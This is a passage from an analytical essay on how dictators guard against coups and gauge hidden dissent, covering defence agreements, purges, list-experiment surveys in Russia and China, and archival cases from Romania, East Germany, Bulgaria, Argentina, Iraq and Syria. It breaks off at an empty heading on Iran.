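Rahman tested this on 160 countries between 1980 and 2010, controlling for lasting differences between countries. The odds of a coup attempt in a given year were less than half as high in countries with at least one agreement. Each further agreement helped less, and after eight to ten, additional ones made no detectable difference. Formal military alliances didn't lower the risk, which counts against the idea that officers simply fear that a foreign ally will intervene.

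Countries that sign these agreements might already have been safer, because a foreign partner may avoid a government that looks about to fall. Rahman tried two other designs to deal with this:

- An instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a country signs agreements but shouldn't affect coups in any other way. Rahman used how many agreements the country's neighbours had signed a year earlier, giving nearer neighbours more weight.
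- A comparison of countries before and after they signed with countries that hadn't signed yet. The two groups had followed similar trends before signing.

Both designs gave the same result as the first analysis, so this measure has better support than most coup-proofing measures. The instrument still rests on an assumption that can fail, because in a region that is becoming calmer, neighbours may sign more agreements and all countries may have fewer coups. The data end in 2010, and they include democracies, so the estimate isn't specific to autocrats.

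Niger in 2023 is a difficult case for the theory. The United States and the European Union halted defence assistance within weeks of the coup, as the theory predicts, but the prospect of losing that assistance hadn't stopped the Guard. Russian troops helped the new ruler survive in 2026. An agreement deters officers less if they expect another foreign power to replace what they lose.

Evidence on narrower kinds of military help is mixed. Some researchers found that foreign military training made coups more likely. Later work with more detailed data traced the effect to a single American programme, a small part of all American training. During the Cold War, Soviet support was associated with a lower risk of collapse among client dictatorships, while American, French and British support was not. One explanation is that the Soviet Union made its clients adopt effective measures against coups.

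### Purges

Sudduth (2017) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators purge their officers when the officers are temporarily unable to remove them, rather than when the dictators are in most danger. An officer who learns that he is about to be dismissed or shot has a strong reason to act first, so a dictator waits until his rivals cannot. The period just after a successful coup is one such time, because the coup has disrupted the elite's ability to organize another.

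If rulers purge when they feel safe, the bias in the earlier example is reversed. Suppose that, among the same two hundred rulers, purging doubles the risk of a coup instead of halving it, and that 80 of those with safe armies purge but only 20 of those with dangerous armies do. The hundred who purge suffer about eleven attempts (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.40 = 11.2), and the hundred who don't suffer about sixteen (20 × 0.02 + 80 × 0.20 = 16.4). Purging would look like a good precaution even though it doubled every ruler's risk. A researcher who finds that purges go with fewer coups has to show that the rulers who purged weren't safer to begin with.

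*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) applies the same reasoning about timing to counterbalancing, and examines how dictators manage to split up their armed forces when the soldiers could retaliate. If dictators choose a safe moment, the timing may also explain some of the success that researchers credit to rival forces.

Recent purges in the Sahel have followed reported plots. Mali arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel after an alleged coup attempt in August 2025, and forced several senior officers to retire that December. Such purges target people who could lead a coup, and *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that high-ranking officers were the largest group among coup leaders between 1950 and 2020. But some coups start in the lower ranks. Tchiani replaced his chief of staff two weeks after the Niamey attack, and allAfrica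 points out that a new high command does not solve soldiers' shortage of ammunition.

### Kin and co-ethnics

Rulers who fill the officer corps with relatives or members of their own group want officers who would be worse off under a new ruler. Saddam Hussein drew heavily on Iraq's Sunni Arab minority to staff his security forces. Milton Obote, who ruled Uganda in the 1960s, was a northerner and trusted northern soldiers more than southern ones.

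The statistics suggest that creating an ethnic army is more dangerous than having one. Kristen Harkness found that officers in African armies resist violently when a ruler starts to build an ethnic army, or when a new ruler starts to dismantle his predecessor's, because they are about to lose their careers and still have their weapons. De Bruin found something similar about rival forces. A ruler who inherits an ethnic army in his favour may therefore be secure, while one who tries to copy him may not survive the attempt.

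Roessler found that African rulers who excluded rival ethnic groups from the central government reduced the risk of a coup but increased the risk of civil war. Members of these groups have no posts in the capital from which to seize power, but they can still rebel in the provinces. A ruler may accept this trade-off because a distant rebellion gives him more time to respond than a coup does.

Belonging to the right group doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Obote came to fear his general Idi Amin, who was also from the north, and demoted him to limit his influence. Amin overthrew him in 1971. It is hard to say whether the demotion came too late to prevent the coup or provoked it, and a dataset that recorded only a demotion followed by a coup couldn't show which.

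### The cost in battle

Measures that protect a ruler from coups can make the army worse at fighting. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt measured the effect in wars between states from 1967 to 1999 by comparing the losses each side inflicted with the losses it suffered. States that had done more coup-proofing than their opponents did worse. Armies that are split into rival forces don't practise working together, and officers whose careers depend on loyalty learn not to show initiative.

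The sample of such wars is small, and a state with a divided army may be weak for other reasons, such as poverty or a hostile population. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) therefore compares units and periods within the same state. Most South Vietnamese divisions had commanders chosen for loyalty, little serious training and a chain of command designed to prevent plots, and they fought poorly. One division that largely escaped these practices fought much better with similar soldiers and equipment. In the war with Iran, Saddam Hussein relaxed his restrictions on part of his army after serious defeats in 1986, and those forces won major offensives in 1988. The cases are few, but poverty or national culture can't explain these differences within the same country.

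Talmadge's cases don't refute McMahon and Slantchev's advice to hire the most competent general, because Saddam did favor competence once he feared defeat. But they show that many rulers passed over the most competent generals until they feared defeat, and that restrictions on training and communication, which McMahon and Slantchev's model leaves out, caused much of the damage to their armies.

War may in turn affect the risk of coups. Piplani and Talmadge found that states in prolonged wars with other states had fewer coups, which agrees with McMahon and Slantchev's prediction for long wars. Officers at the front are also busy and far from the capital, which may make coups harder to organize. Part of the relationship could run the other way, because rulers with loyal armies may be more willing to fight long wars.

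Wars inside a country seem to be different. The officers who took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023 all argued that civilians had failed against the jihadists and that the army would do better. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general should be reluctant to inherit such a war. Their point about information might explain the difference, since officers who believed better leadership could win the war would have had less to fear from taking over. Three years after Niger's coup, soldiers fighting the same war turned on the general who had promised to do better.

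## Survey experiments that measure hidden dissent

Lists of coups leave out most people who dislike an autocrat, because most never act against him. Some of them even tell pollsters that they support him. To estimate how many people hide their dislike this way, researchers use a list experiment, a survey method that shows how common a sensitive view is without any respondent revealing their own.

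Researchers randomly split a sample into two groups. People in one group see three harmless items and say how many they agree with, but not which. The other group sees the same three items plus a sensitive one, such as support for the president. If the first group agrees with 1.1 items on average and the second with 1.7, the extra 0.6 comes from the added item, so about 60 percent support the president. If 80 percent say they support him when an interviewer asks directly, about 20 percentage points of his stated support are false.

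The 20-point gap means that a quarter of the people who claim to support him don't, so most of his popularity is genuine. But half of the 40 percent who don't support him say that they do.

### What can go wrong with a list

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, ran list experiments in Russia in January and March 2015, when Vladimir Putin's approval rating was close to 90 percent. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, interviewed about 1,600 people face to face each time. In January, people shown a list of three other party leaders supported 1.11 of them on average, and people whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. The difference puts Putin's support at 81 percent, compared with 86 percent when people were asked directly. Replacing the party leaders with Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin gave 79 percent.

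A list experiment with 1,600 people is too small to show whether a five-point gap is real. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 1, comparing two groups of 800 gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. Asking all 1,600 people directly gives a margin of about two points, and a list experiment would need about 40,000 respondents to match that.

Fear can also distort the answers. Anyone who agrees with nothing on the longer list has to answer zero, which reveals that they don't support the president. Suppose in the first example that 30 percent of people agree with none of the harmless items, among supporters and non-supporters alike. Then 12 percent of the second group (30 percent of the 40 percent who don't support him) would honestly answer zero. If they all say one instead, the group's average rises from 1.7 to 1.82, and the estimate of his support rises from 60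 to 72 percent.

Frye and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. In January 2015, 33 percent of those who saw Putin listed with the three former leaders said they supported exactly one of the four. If all of them really supported nobody and were afraid to say so, Putin's support would be only 47 percent. The researchers thought this implausible because it would mean that nobody supported Putin alone.

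A list can also make a ruler look less popular than he is. Someone who would count a minor party leader on a list of three may leave him out when Putin is there for comparison. Researchers call this tendency to undercount items on a longer list artificial deflation. Suppose 80 percent really do support the president in the first example, but seeing his name lowers the average count for the other three items from 1.1 to 0.9. The second group's average is then 0.9 + 0.8, or 1.7, as before, so the researchers would report 20 points of falsification even though nobody had lied.

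To check for deflation, researchers can run a placebo list, in which the added item is something people have no reason to lie about. Frye and colleagues used Fidel Castro, who is well known in Russia but has little to do with its politics. When asked directly, 60 percent said they supported him, while the list estimate was 51 percent, a gap about as large as Putin's. When the added item was being over 55, both methods gave about 28 percent, so deflation may be specific to questions about politicians. The researchers concluded that most of Putin's support was genuine.

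### Putin's ratings after 2020

The researchers repeated the experiment four times between November 2020 and June 2021, and again in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that the gap for Putin had grown a great deal, but so had the gaps for politicians whom respondents had no obvious reason to lie about.

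| Survey | Politician | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Putin | 88% | 79–80% | 8–9 |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| March 2021 | Alexei Navalny, opposition leader | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
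| June 2021 | Pavel Grudinin, former Communist candidate | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Frye and colleagues think the lists probably deflate support and that Putin is roughly as popular as the polls indicate. Without the placebos, they might have reported that a fifth of Russians were pretending to support him. That explanation would also require Russians to be pretending to like Castro and Brezhnev while feeling free to admit supporting Navalny, whom the state had just arrested. If the lists do deflate support, Navalny was probably more popular than the polls indicated. Frye and colleagues can't rule out that deflation differs from one politician to another for unknown reasons, in which case these lists can't measure anybody's popularity.

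Careless answers don't explain the pattern. People who answer at random pull every estimate towards 50 percent, which would lower Putin's figure and raise Grudinin's, but Grudinin's fell. In June 2022, a version that replaced the other politicians with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level" still gave gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

A biased list can still show change if its bias stays the same. Between June 2021 and June 2022, Putin's support rose by 15 points on the direct question and by about as much on the lists, so the researchers conclude that the invasion probably made him more popular. But Rosenfeld (2022), in *Survey Research in Russia*, cites a finding by Henry Hale, also based on data from 2015, that misreporting was an important reason for the earlier rise in Putin's ratings after Russia annexed Crimea.

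### Support for the war

*Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) reports a list experiment run on 4 April 2022 with 3,000 people on Toloka, a Russian website that pays people for small tasks. The harmless items on the list were payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and measures to prevent abortion. Asked directly, 68 percent said they supported the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine, but the list experiment put support at 53 percent. The published version, *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022), used new data, and its figures were 71 and 61 percent.

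Artificial deflation could explain some or all of these gaps. But in the April data, the gap was concentrated among people who said they disliked taking risks. In that group, 66 percent said they supported the war when asked directly, while the list experiment put support at 46 percent. The two methods gave similar results among people more willing to take risks. Deflation should affect both groups, so fear seems the more likely explanation, although each half of the sample is small for a list experiment.

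People may hide their views for reasons other than fear. In the later data, 87 percent of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, but in the list experiment their support was similar to everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub think some of them were conforming to what they believed was the accepted opinion.

Toloka's users are younger, more urban and better educated than Russians in general. Weighting the April sample to match the population on gender, age and education raised measured support for the war to 71 percent when people were asked directly and 61 percent in the list experiment. Older and less educated people were more likely to support the war sincerely, so fewer of them had opposition to hide. A majority supported the war even on the lower estimates. Chapkovski and Schaub also point out that opposing the war is different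 from opposing Putin.

### Estimates from China

Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018) used four list experiments in a web survey and found that Chinese respondents overstated their support for the regime by 16 to 22 points. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects this and other results. In a 2013 survey, a list experiment lowered estimated trust in the national government by only 4 points. Later studies, using what Hickel calls more advanced methods, found that 62 to 77 percent of people trusted or supported national leaders or the central government.

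The largest gap he includes comes from Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), who surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. When asked directly, about 94 percent said they supported Xi Jinping, but the list estimates were 65 to 70 percent. Of those who said directly that they wouldn't protest, only 8 percent gave fear as the reason, while the list estimate was that fear kept about 40 percent of respondents from protesting. Deflation can't explain that result, because it would make the list figure lower. Careless answers might, since they pull a low figure towards 50 percent.

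If these estimates are right, about four-fifths of the people who didn't support Xi said they did. The published figures for Russia imply that about a quarter of those who didn't support the war claimed to support it (10 points out of 39). Yet even in the list experiments, majorities supported Xi and the war. A ruler can therefore be popular and still know very little about his opponents. These shares are the closest thing researchers have to a measure of q, which in Gehlbach and colleagues' model is the chance that the public cheers an unpopular ruler. But they measure how many individuals hide their views, while q describes the public as a whole.

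### People who say nothing

Some researchers look for signs of fear in how often people skip survey questions about the regime. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) found that people in many autocracies skip these questions no more often than people in democracies, which casts doubt on the idea that they widely fake support. People skipped them more often in regimes where nobody competes with the ruler in elections. The measure misses anyone who finds it safer to say "I approve" than "I don't know".

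Only 43 percent of the Russians whom Levada approached in June 2022 took part in its survey, according to Frye and colleagues. Rosenfeld shows that Levada's refusal rates hardly changed after the invasion, so there is little sign that the war frightened people away. In the summer of 2022, she and her colleagues warned some potential respondents that the police might obtain their personal information, but this made no difference to who took part. Many people paid no attention to the warning, and the rest seemed to assume already that the state might be watching.

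An article in China Leadership Monitor suggests that some respondents in China may treat a survey as a test with right answers. They rarely know who the researchers are or whether the government can see what they write.

People who stay silent about politics don't necessarily oppose the regime. *Russian Society and the War*, published by Re: Russia, describes a July 2025 online survey of 2,000 Russians. Just over a quarter had strong positive feelings about politics, such as pride and trust, and these people strongly supported Putin. Much of the rest of the public seems to avoid politics. Re: Russia also notes that people may back a leader because they think most others do. Such support is sincere, and a poll should count it, but it could disappear quickly if people learned that others had stopped backing the leader.

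Researchers have also tried indirect methods that don't rely on counting. Riddle's *Russians want peace but on their own terms* describes a July 2025 experiment in which 3,600 Russians chose between continuing the war and starting talks on terms that the researchers varied at random. Researchers can compare these choices to work out how much each term matters without asking anyone to criticize the government. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) reviews the evidence on surveys in autocracies and suggests that people may falsify their answers less than researchers usually assume, and that direct questions sometimes work better than lists.

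### Could a ruler run the same study?

Frye and colleagues observed in 2015 that an autocrat needs accurate polls more than an elected leader does, because he has no free elections or free press from which to learn what people think. *Kremlin uses secret polling network to track war support and Putin approval*, published by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes closed surveys run for Russia's rulers by state research centres and security agencies, including the Federal Protective Service, which guards the president. The article relays a June 2026 report by Verstka, an independent Russian outlet, which cited sources inside the state pollster VTsIOM and others close to the presidential administration.

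A ruler could pay for the 40,000 interviews that a precise list experiment needs, and for as many placebo lists as he liked, but he would struggle to persuade people that their answers were safe. A list protects people less the more the state already knows about them. Suppose the security service knows that, of the three leaders listed with Putin, a man supports only Stalin. If he answers "one", it can infer that he doesn't support Putin. Readers raised a similar objection to the April 2022 experiment, and Chapkovski and Schaub agreed that careful respondents might still hide their views.

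A dictator who used surveys to measure dissent would also have to resist using them to find his opponents, because the answers would soon be worthless if he punished people for them. Rosenfeld knew of no case up to October 2022 in which the Russian authorities had punished anyone for an answer to a pollster.

A ruler's pollsters also have reason to fear reporting that the public is angry. In China, Yang Guansan surveyed public opinion in the years before the 1989 protests. After the crackdown, investigators found his report on the desk of Zhao Ziyang, the Party leader who had just lost his post. The authorities blamed Yang for instigating the unrest and sent him to Qincheng, a prison for senior political prisoners, according to an article in the journal American Affairs.

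Pollsters can also please a ruler without inventing data. In June 2022, an honest pollster could have defended telling Putin that either 84 or 63 percent of Russians supported him. Methods can also change at convenient times. VTsIOM's published approval rating for Putin fell by 12.2 points between late December 2025 and late April 2026, to 65.6 percent, and in May the agency announced a new method (The Kyiv Independent, *After Putin approval rating hits wartime low, Russia's state pollster revises methodology*, 2026). The change may have had good technical reasons, but it made the new figures harder to compare with the old ones just when the trend mattered most. The fall shows that many Russians were still willing to tell a state pollster that they disapproved of Putin.

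Even with an accurate percentage, a ruler wouldn't know whether a revolt was close, because in Kuran's model that depends on how many other protesters each person needs to see before joining. He also couldn't use a list experiment on the insiders who are most likely to remove him, because with twenty generals split into two groups of ten, the margin of error would be almost 90 points either way.

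## Archives and case histories of repressive regimes

Historians can sometimes learn from police files, recordings and witness testimony what a ruler's spies told him about his generals and how he responded, which surveys can't reveal. But they mostly get this evidence only after a regime has fallen, and a dictator's fall attracts far more attention than his quiet years in power. Anyone who knows dictatorships mainly from famous collapses will therefore think them more fragile than they are. Researchers who study only fallen regimes also can't tell whether a particular weakness caused the fall, since the survivors may have had it too.

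### Romania, December 1989

Ceauşescu had some reason to expect applause when he stepped onto the balcony on 21 December 1989. Gehlbach and colleagues recall that tens of thousands of Romanians cheered him in the square below it in August 1968, when he denounced the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia. Many of them probably meant it, because he was defying Moscow. But his officials staged rallies over the next twenty years, and he could not have judged from the cheering there when people stopped meaning it.

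Ceaușescu knew that part of Romania was in revolt. He gave his speech to a crowd in Bucharest to condemn unrest in the western city of Timişoara, where soldiers and police had already shot protesters, and that night his forces killed protesters in Bucharest as well. His ignorance of the public mood explains why he called the crowd together, but not why he fell the next day, when his forces were already shooting.

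On the morning of 22 December, state radio announced that the defence minister, Vasile Milea, was a traitor and had killed himself. Many people suspected Ceauşescu of ordering Milea's death. General Victor Stănculescu, who took over Milea's duties, sent the troops back to their barracks. Crowds broke into the Central Committee building, and Ceauşescu escaped from its roof by helicopter. The army had him in custody by the end of the day, and on 25 December a military tribunal tried him and his wife and had them shot.

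Stănculescu is a good example of Paine's argument that officers who expect to keep their careers have little reason to save a ruler. He took part in the crackdown in Timişoara, then had a doctor put his healthy leg in plaster to avoid further orders. The new government made him a minister. Courts later convicted him over the killings in Timişoara, and his fifteen-year prison sentence became final only in 2008.

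The records of these days include film of the speech, a recording of the trial and later accounts by generals. Some of the generals faced prosecution, so they had reason to emphasize that they had changed sides and to play down the shooting before that. The film shows that the jeers surprised Ceauşescu, but he may have known that people hated him and assumed they were too frightened to show it.

### What the Stasi told its leaders

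East Germany's rulers had far better information. Their secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files after reunification. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the number of collaborators is an estimate, which the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised from 174,000. About one in 57 of the country's 16 million people was working for the Stasi in some way.

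The Stasi, East Germany's state security ministry, built its system of reports after the 1953 uprising took it by surprise. Unrest among workers spread to fourteen of the country's fifteen provinces, and the leadership hadn't received enough warning, Martin Dimitrov writes in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), a study of how Communist regimes found out what people thought. From the 1970s, a central unit compiled the ministry's information into reports for the minister and the party leadership, some of them weekly, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's documents.

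Some of these reports were accurate. In 1983 the Stasi forecast that the peace movement, which had grown under the protection of the Protestant church, could help to destabilize the country. It expected more opposition groups to form around the environment, human rights and unofficial art and music. Dimitrov cites the forecast from the archive of Bulgaria's interior ministry and finds that the Stasi's own reports from 1988 and 1989 confirm it. Malycha (2014) describes in *Staatssicherheit und Wirtschaftskrise* how the Stasi also warned about the economy during the 1980s, with varying frankness.

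By the autumn of 1989, Stasi reports described the collapse of the party's support. On 11 September the Stasi reported that party members now hardly differed from people outside the party, according to a selection of its secret reports published by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive. In another report, held in the Stasi-Mediathek, it told the leadership that even the regime's supporters were now criticizing the regime. On 9 October the Stasi counted 70,000 people marching in Leipzig, chanting "We are the people!" and calling for nonviolence.

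A historian who knows how 1989 ended will notice the Stasi reports that predicted it. To judge the agency's accuracy, we would also need to know how many of its other forecasts were wrong, and an agency that depends on finding enemies has reason to predict more of them. But the 1989 reports described what was happening at the time, and later events confirmed them.

Erich Honecker, the East German leader, may not have given the Stasi's reports much weight. After his fall he said that they read like the West German press. Even if he had believed them, acting on them could have done serious harm to his government, which relied on West German credit. In January 1989 he tried to persuade a Soviet diplomat, Yuri Kashlev, to oppose the legalization of independent human rights groups at an international conference in Vienna. According to Staadt's *Die DDR zuletzt*, he said that only repression could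 stop such groups, and that prosecuting their members would bring "massive" hostile campaigns from NATO and West Germany. By October he could no longer count on Soviet troops to put down a revolt, as they had in 1953, and the armed men waiting in Leipzig on 9 October let the marchers pass.

The reports also helped Honecker's rivals. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, on 16 October the Stasi's minister, Erich Mielke, sent Egon Krenz a report on the public's growing hostility to the party and the government. Krenz was about to challenge Honecker. The next day he and other members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, forced Honecker out, and Mielke joined in demanding his resignation. A ruler needs his secret police to report how unpopular he is, but they can give the same information to a rival.

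### Letters of complaint

East Germany was not unusual in this respect. Dimitrov used party, police and news agency archives and 96 interviews to compare Bulgaria with China. Both were unitary states with no foreign troops, and ethnic minorities made up around a tenth of the population in each, but Communist rule ended in Bulgaria and continued in China. Including a regime that survived partly corrects the bias towards studying famous collapses, though China's archives are much less open than Bulgaria's.

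Dimitrov argues that Communist regimes could solve the dictator's dilemma by building institutions to collect information. In the early years these mostly helped the police punish opposition that had already appeared. Later they helped officials spot discontent in advance and buy it off. To be useful, the information had to be detailed enough to act on. Dimitrov told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that Bulgaria, East Germany and the Soviet Union all collected jokes about the regime, and one Bulgarian report covered people's dreams, but officials didn't know what to do with them. A joke about the leader isn't necessarily a sign of discontent, since the person telling it may only want to make people laugh.

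Citizens' complaints were more useful. People wrote to the authorities to ask for housing or jobs, or to report unpaid wages or pensions. Dimitrov thinks these letters are free of preference falsification, because someone who needs a flat has no reason to pretend he already has one. People under surveillance are harder to interpret, because they may know someone is listening and change their behavior. In *What the Party Wanted to Know*, Dimitrov describes how Bulgaria's leaders treated complaints as a "barometer of public opinion". *The Case of the Soviet Union During the Brezhnev Era* finds that Soviet leaders used three sources, none sufficient alone: the KGB to follow political dissent, opinion polls to follow general satisfaction, and letters to learn what people wanted the state to give them.

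People who write to officials about a leaking roof describe the roof honestly. Their letters may reveal little about whether they would join a revolt, and probably include some flattery of the officials who can make the repair. Party officials were also interested in how many people wrote. Dimitrov expected complaints to rise as the regimes of Eastern Europe approached collapse, but found that they fell. Officials saw the fall as a loss of trust, since people complain to a government only if they think it might help. Once they stop believing that, they are more likely to protest in the street. In China, Xi Jinping's father, Xi Zhongxun, also took a large number of complaints as a sign of trust.

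A ruler who only counts letters of complaint can easily misread a drop, because people may write less when their roofs have been repaired or when they have given up hope. He needs other information to tell which, as he does when the streets are quiet.

Complaints gave the regimes much less information about ethnic minorities. In Bulgaria and China, minorities complained less and the police recruited too few informers among them. Both states resorted to repression and forced assimilation. The 1959 uprising in Lhasa largely surprised Mao, who had not believed that discontent in other Tibetan areas would spread to the city.

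Todor Zhivkov, who had ruled Bulgaria for 35 years, knew in the summer of 1989 that unrest was widespread and that members of his Politburo were plotting against him. They removed him in November. Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* that information helps a ruler only if he can act on it. To buy off discontent he needs economic growth, and to repress selectively he needs people to be somewhat afraid already. By the late 1980s Bulgaria was sliding into an economic crisis and people had lost most of their fear, so only mass repression would have worked, and the regime lacked the capacity for it. Matovski (2024), reviewing the book, stresses that Zhivkov's opponents found the courage to act only after reading security reports about popular discontent.

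By one count, insiders removed most dictators who fell by force, and Dimitrov counts nineteen Communist leaders whose own Politburos voted them out. If many of the plotters acted because they knew the public had turned against the leader, the public deserves part of the credit. The risk of such plots may also be a reason for a ruler to prefer that his enforcers know less, even if he then knows less himself.

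The argument that these regimes knew what was coming but couldn't act is hard to test, because when a regime falls we can say that it lacked the money or the fear it needed, and when it survives, that it had enough. Dimitrov's conditions would be more convincing if someone measured growth and fear in advance and used them to predict which regimes would fall. China, which had growth and was willing to shoot protesters in 1989, fits his account, but it differs from Bulgaria in many other ways, including its size and its much more rural population.

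### Who joined Argentina's secret police

Secret police files show what agents reported, but rarely how good they were at their jobs. Argentina is an exception because researchers can match the names of its secret police officers with their marks at the military academy. The military took power there in 1976 and governed until 1983. Its main secret police unit, Intelligence Battalion 601, spied on, kidnapped and tortured people it suspected of subversion, and took a leading part in the disappearance of thousands of them.

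In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel combined a list of the battalion's members, which Argentina's justice ministry published in 2015, with a register of army careers. Their data cover 4,287 officers who graduated between 1947 and 1975, 152 of whom served in the battalion. They ranked each officer within his graduating class and accounted for his branch of the army, age, home province and training.

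A typical infantry officer had an estimated 2.5 percent chance of joining the battalion if he had graduated at the top of his class and a 9 percent chance if he had graduated at the bottom. By these estimates, roughly two-thirds of the battalion's officers came from the lower half of their classes. But about nine in ten of the worst graduates never joined, and class rank and the other measures together explain only a small part of the variation in who did.

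Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the pattern to how armies promote people. Under the Argentine army's up-or-out system, officers who were repeatedly passed over had to retire. Officers with poor marks rarely got into the advanced courses that led to senior posts, and without that training they were also less attractive to civilian employers. The secret police offered them another route to promotion. Abler officers had little reason to compete for such unpleasant work, and a man who did it could show his loyalty.

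Several other findings fit this account:

- Members of the battalion stayed in the army about 16 months longer than officers with similar marks from the same classes, and retired at higher ranks.
- Members with poor marks were more likely to start in the department that carried out the kidnappings.
- Class rank made no detectable difference to promotion inside the battalion, though it mattered a great deal in the rest of the army.

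The records list who served in the battalion, but not who applied. Officers could state their preferences each year, but the general staff decided. The same pattern would appear if able officers had also applied and the staff had kept them for other work, or if the staff had sent the battalion the men it could most easily spare. Scharpf and Gläßel think the preferences of both the officers and the staff mattered.

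Such men are useful to a dictator because an officer with no future elsewhere is easier to keep loyal, as Zakharov argues about aides with poor prospects. But Scharpf and Gläßel expect poorly qualified agents to be worse at telling the regime's enemies from everyone else, so the public would suffer too. Other regimes seem to have understood this trade-off. Scharpf and Gläßel cite Alexandru Drăghici, a Romanian interior minister, who knew that his secret police had little education and thought that revolutionary enthusiasm made up for it.

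The same ambition can lead officers to turn against the ruler. Scharpf and Gläßel's later book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship* (2026), uses career data on 15,000 Argentine officers. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), it finds that men whose careers had stalled either joined the units that carried out repression or took part in coups to get a better post under a new leader. Matthews, a political scientist who reviewed the book, adds that able officers may also rebel if the regime keeps promoting more violent colleagues over them. A ruler who rewards violence may therefore keep the weaker officers but lose the abler ones. Matthews was less convinced that the argument applies to the book's other cases, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the Gambia, where the data are less detailed.

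### Saddam Hussein's generals

Saddam Hussein is the usual example of a dictator who promoted incompetents because they were loyal. He favoured Sunni Arabs, members of the Baath party and men from around his home town of Tikrit. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, many of these officers commanded badly. Their slow advance gave the Iranian army, still in disorder after the revolution of 1979, time to recover and push them back. Saddam replaced many of the officers, and the army improved.

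McMahon and Slantchev think Saddam wanted competent generals from the start but was wrong about how to find them. The party had a slogan that the good military man is the good Baathist, and he seems to have believed it. On this view, he learned from the war which officers were able and promoted them, though he still chose mostly from the groups he trusted.

If Saddam had tolerated able generals only because he needed them against Iran, he should have removed them after the war ended in 1988, whereas if he had always wanted the ablest men he could find, he should have kept them. To test these two explanations, McMahon and Slantchev followed the careers of the 27 men besides Saddam who held posts in the high command in 1987 or 1988.

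| What happened to them by 1990 or 1991 | Men |
|---|---|
| Kept the same position | 11 |
| Received a promotion | 8 |
| Retired | 2 |
| Died in combat | 1 |
| Died in an accident | 1 |
| Unknown | 4 |

Nineteen of the 27 men kept their posts or were promoted. Even if Saddam purged all four men whose fate is unknown, he kept 19 of the 25 who hadn't died, or 76 percent.

McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence "only suggestive". It is a count of who stayed, and it rests on the assumption that men who held high posts late in a war had proved their ability. Some of them may have held those posts because Saddam trusted them. The period is also short, since he invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again needed good generals. Reports of accidental deaths in Saddam's Iraq were also not always reliable. His defence minister and cousin, Adnan Khairallah, who was popular in the army, died in a helicopter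 crash in 1989, and many Iraqis thought that Saddam had arranged it.

The numbers are evidence against the simplest account, in which a dictator dismisses every capable officer as soon as he can. But they are compatible with a ruler who kept most of his generals and watched them closely. Talmadge found that restrictions on training and communication did much of the damage, which suggests that Iraq's army could have fought badly even under capable officers.

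### Syria, November and December 2024

McMahon and Slantchev count eight successful coups in Syria between 1950 and 1970, the last of which brought Hafez al-Assad to power. He and his son Bashar then ruled for 54 years without another successful coup. They protected themselves against coups by giving the most sensitive commands to relatives and members of their own Alawite minority. When the army received advanced T-72 tanks, Alawite-led units got them first.

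On 27 November 2024 a coalition of rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that controlled part of northwest Syria, attacked government territory. Within days they held most of Aleppo, the country's second city. Hama fell on 5 December, and on 8 December the rebels entered Damascus and Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. Soldiers left their positions, took off their uniforms and went home, and about two thousand crossed into Iraq.

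Most of Assad's soldiers had little to lose. After years of war and inflation, a soldier's pay was worth at most a few tens of dollars a month. Soldiers took bribes at checkpoints, and many paid their officers to let them stay at home, so units were much smaller than their rosters. These payments supplemented wages that the state could not afford, but the harm to the army appeared only when the rebels attacked. Dragu and Przeworski's model predicts something similar, since agents who live on corruption have less reason to protect the ruler. Because the rosters were false, the staff at Assad's headquarters may also not have known how weak the army was.

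Bashar al-Assad announced a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers, but not conscripts, on 4 December 2024. By then no raise could have worked, because soldiers had little reason to expect a government that had just lost Aleppo and was about to lose Hama to keep paying them.

Assad had survived earlier defeats with help from the Russian air force, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and struck Iran's officers in Syria. Russian aircraft bombed the rebels, but no foreign ground force came to stop their advance.

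We know about the collapse mostly from interviews with former soldiers and from documents that Assad's intelligence agencies left behind. Deserters have reason to talk about bad pay and cruel officers, especially now that the people who won are in charge. But we don't need their memories to know how fast the army retreated, and the pay decree shows that Assad himself thought money was part of the problem.

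### Iran, January 2026

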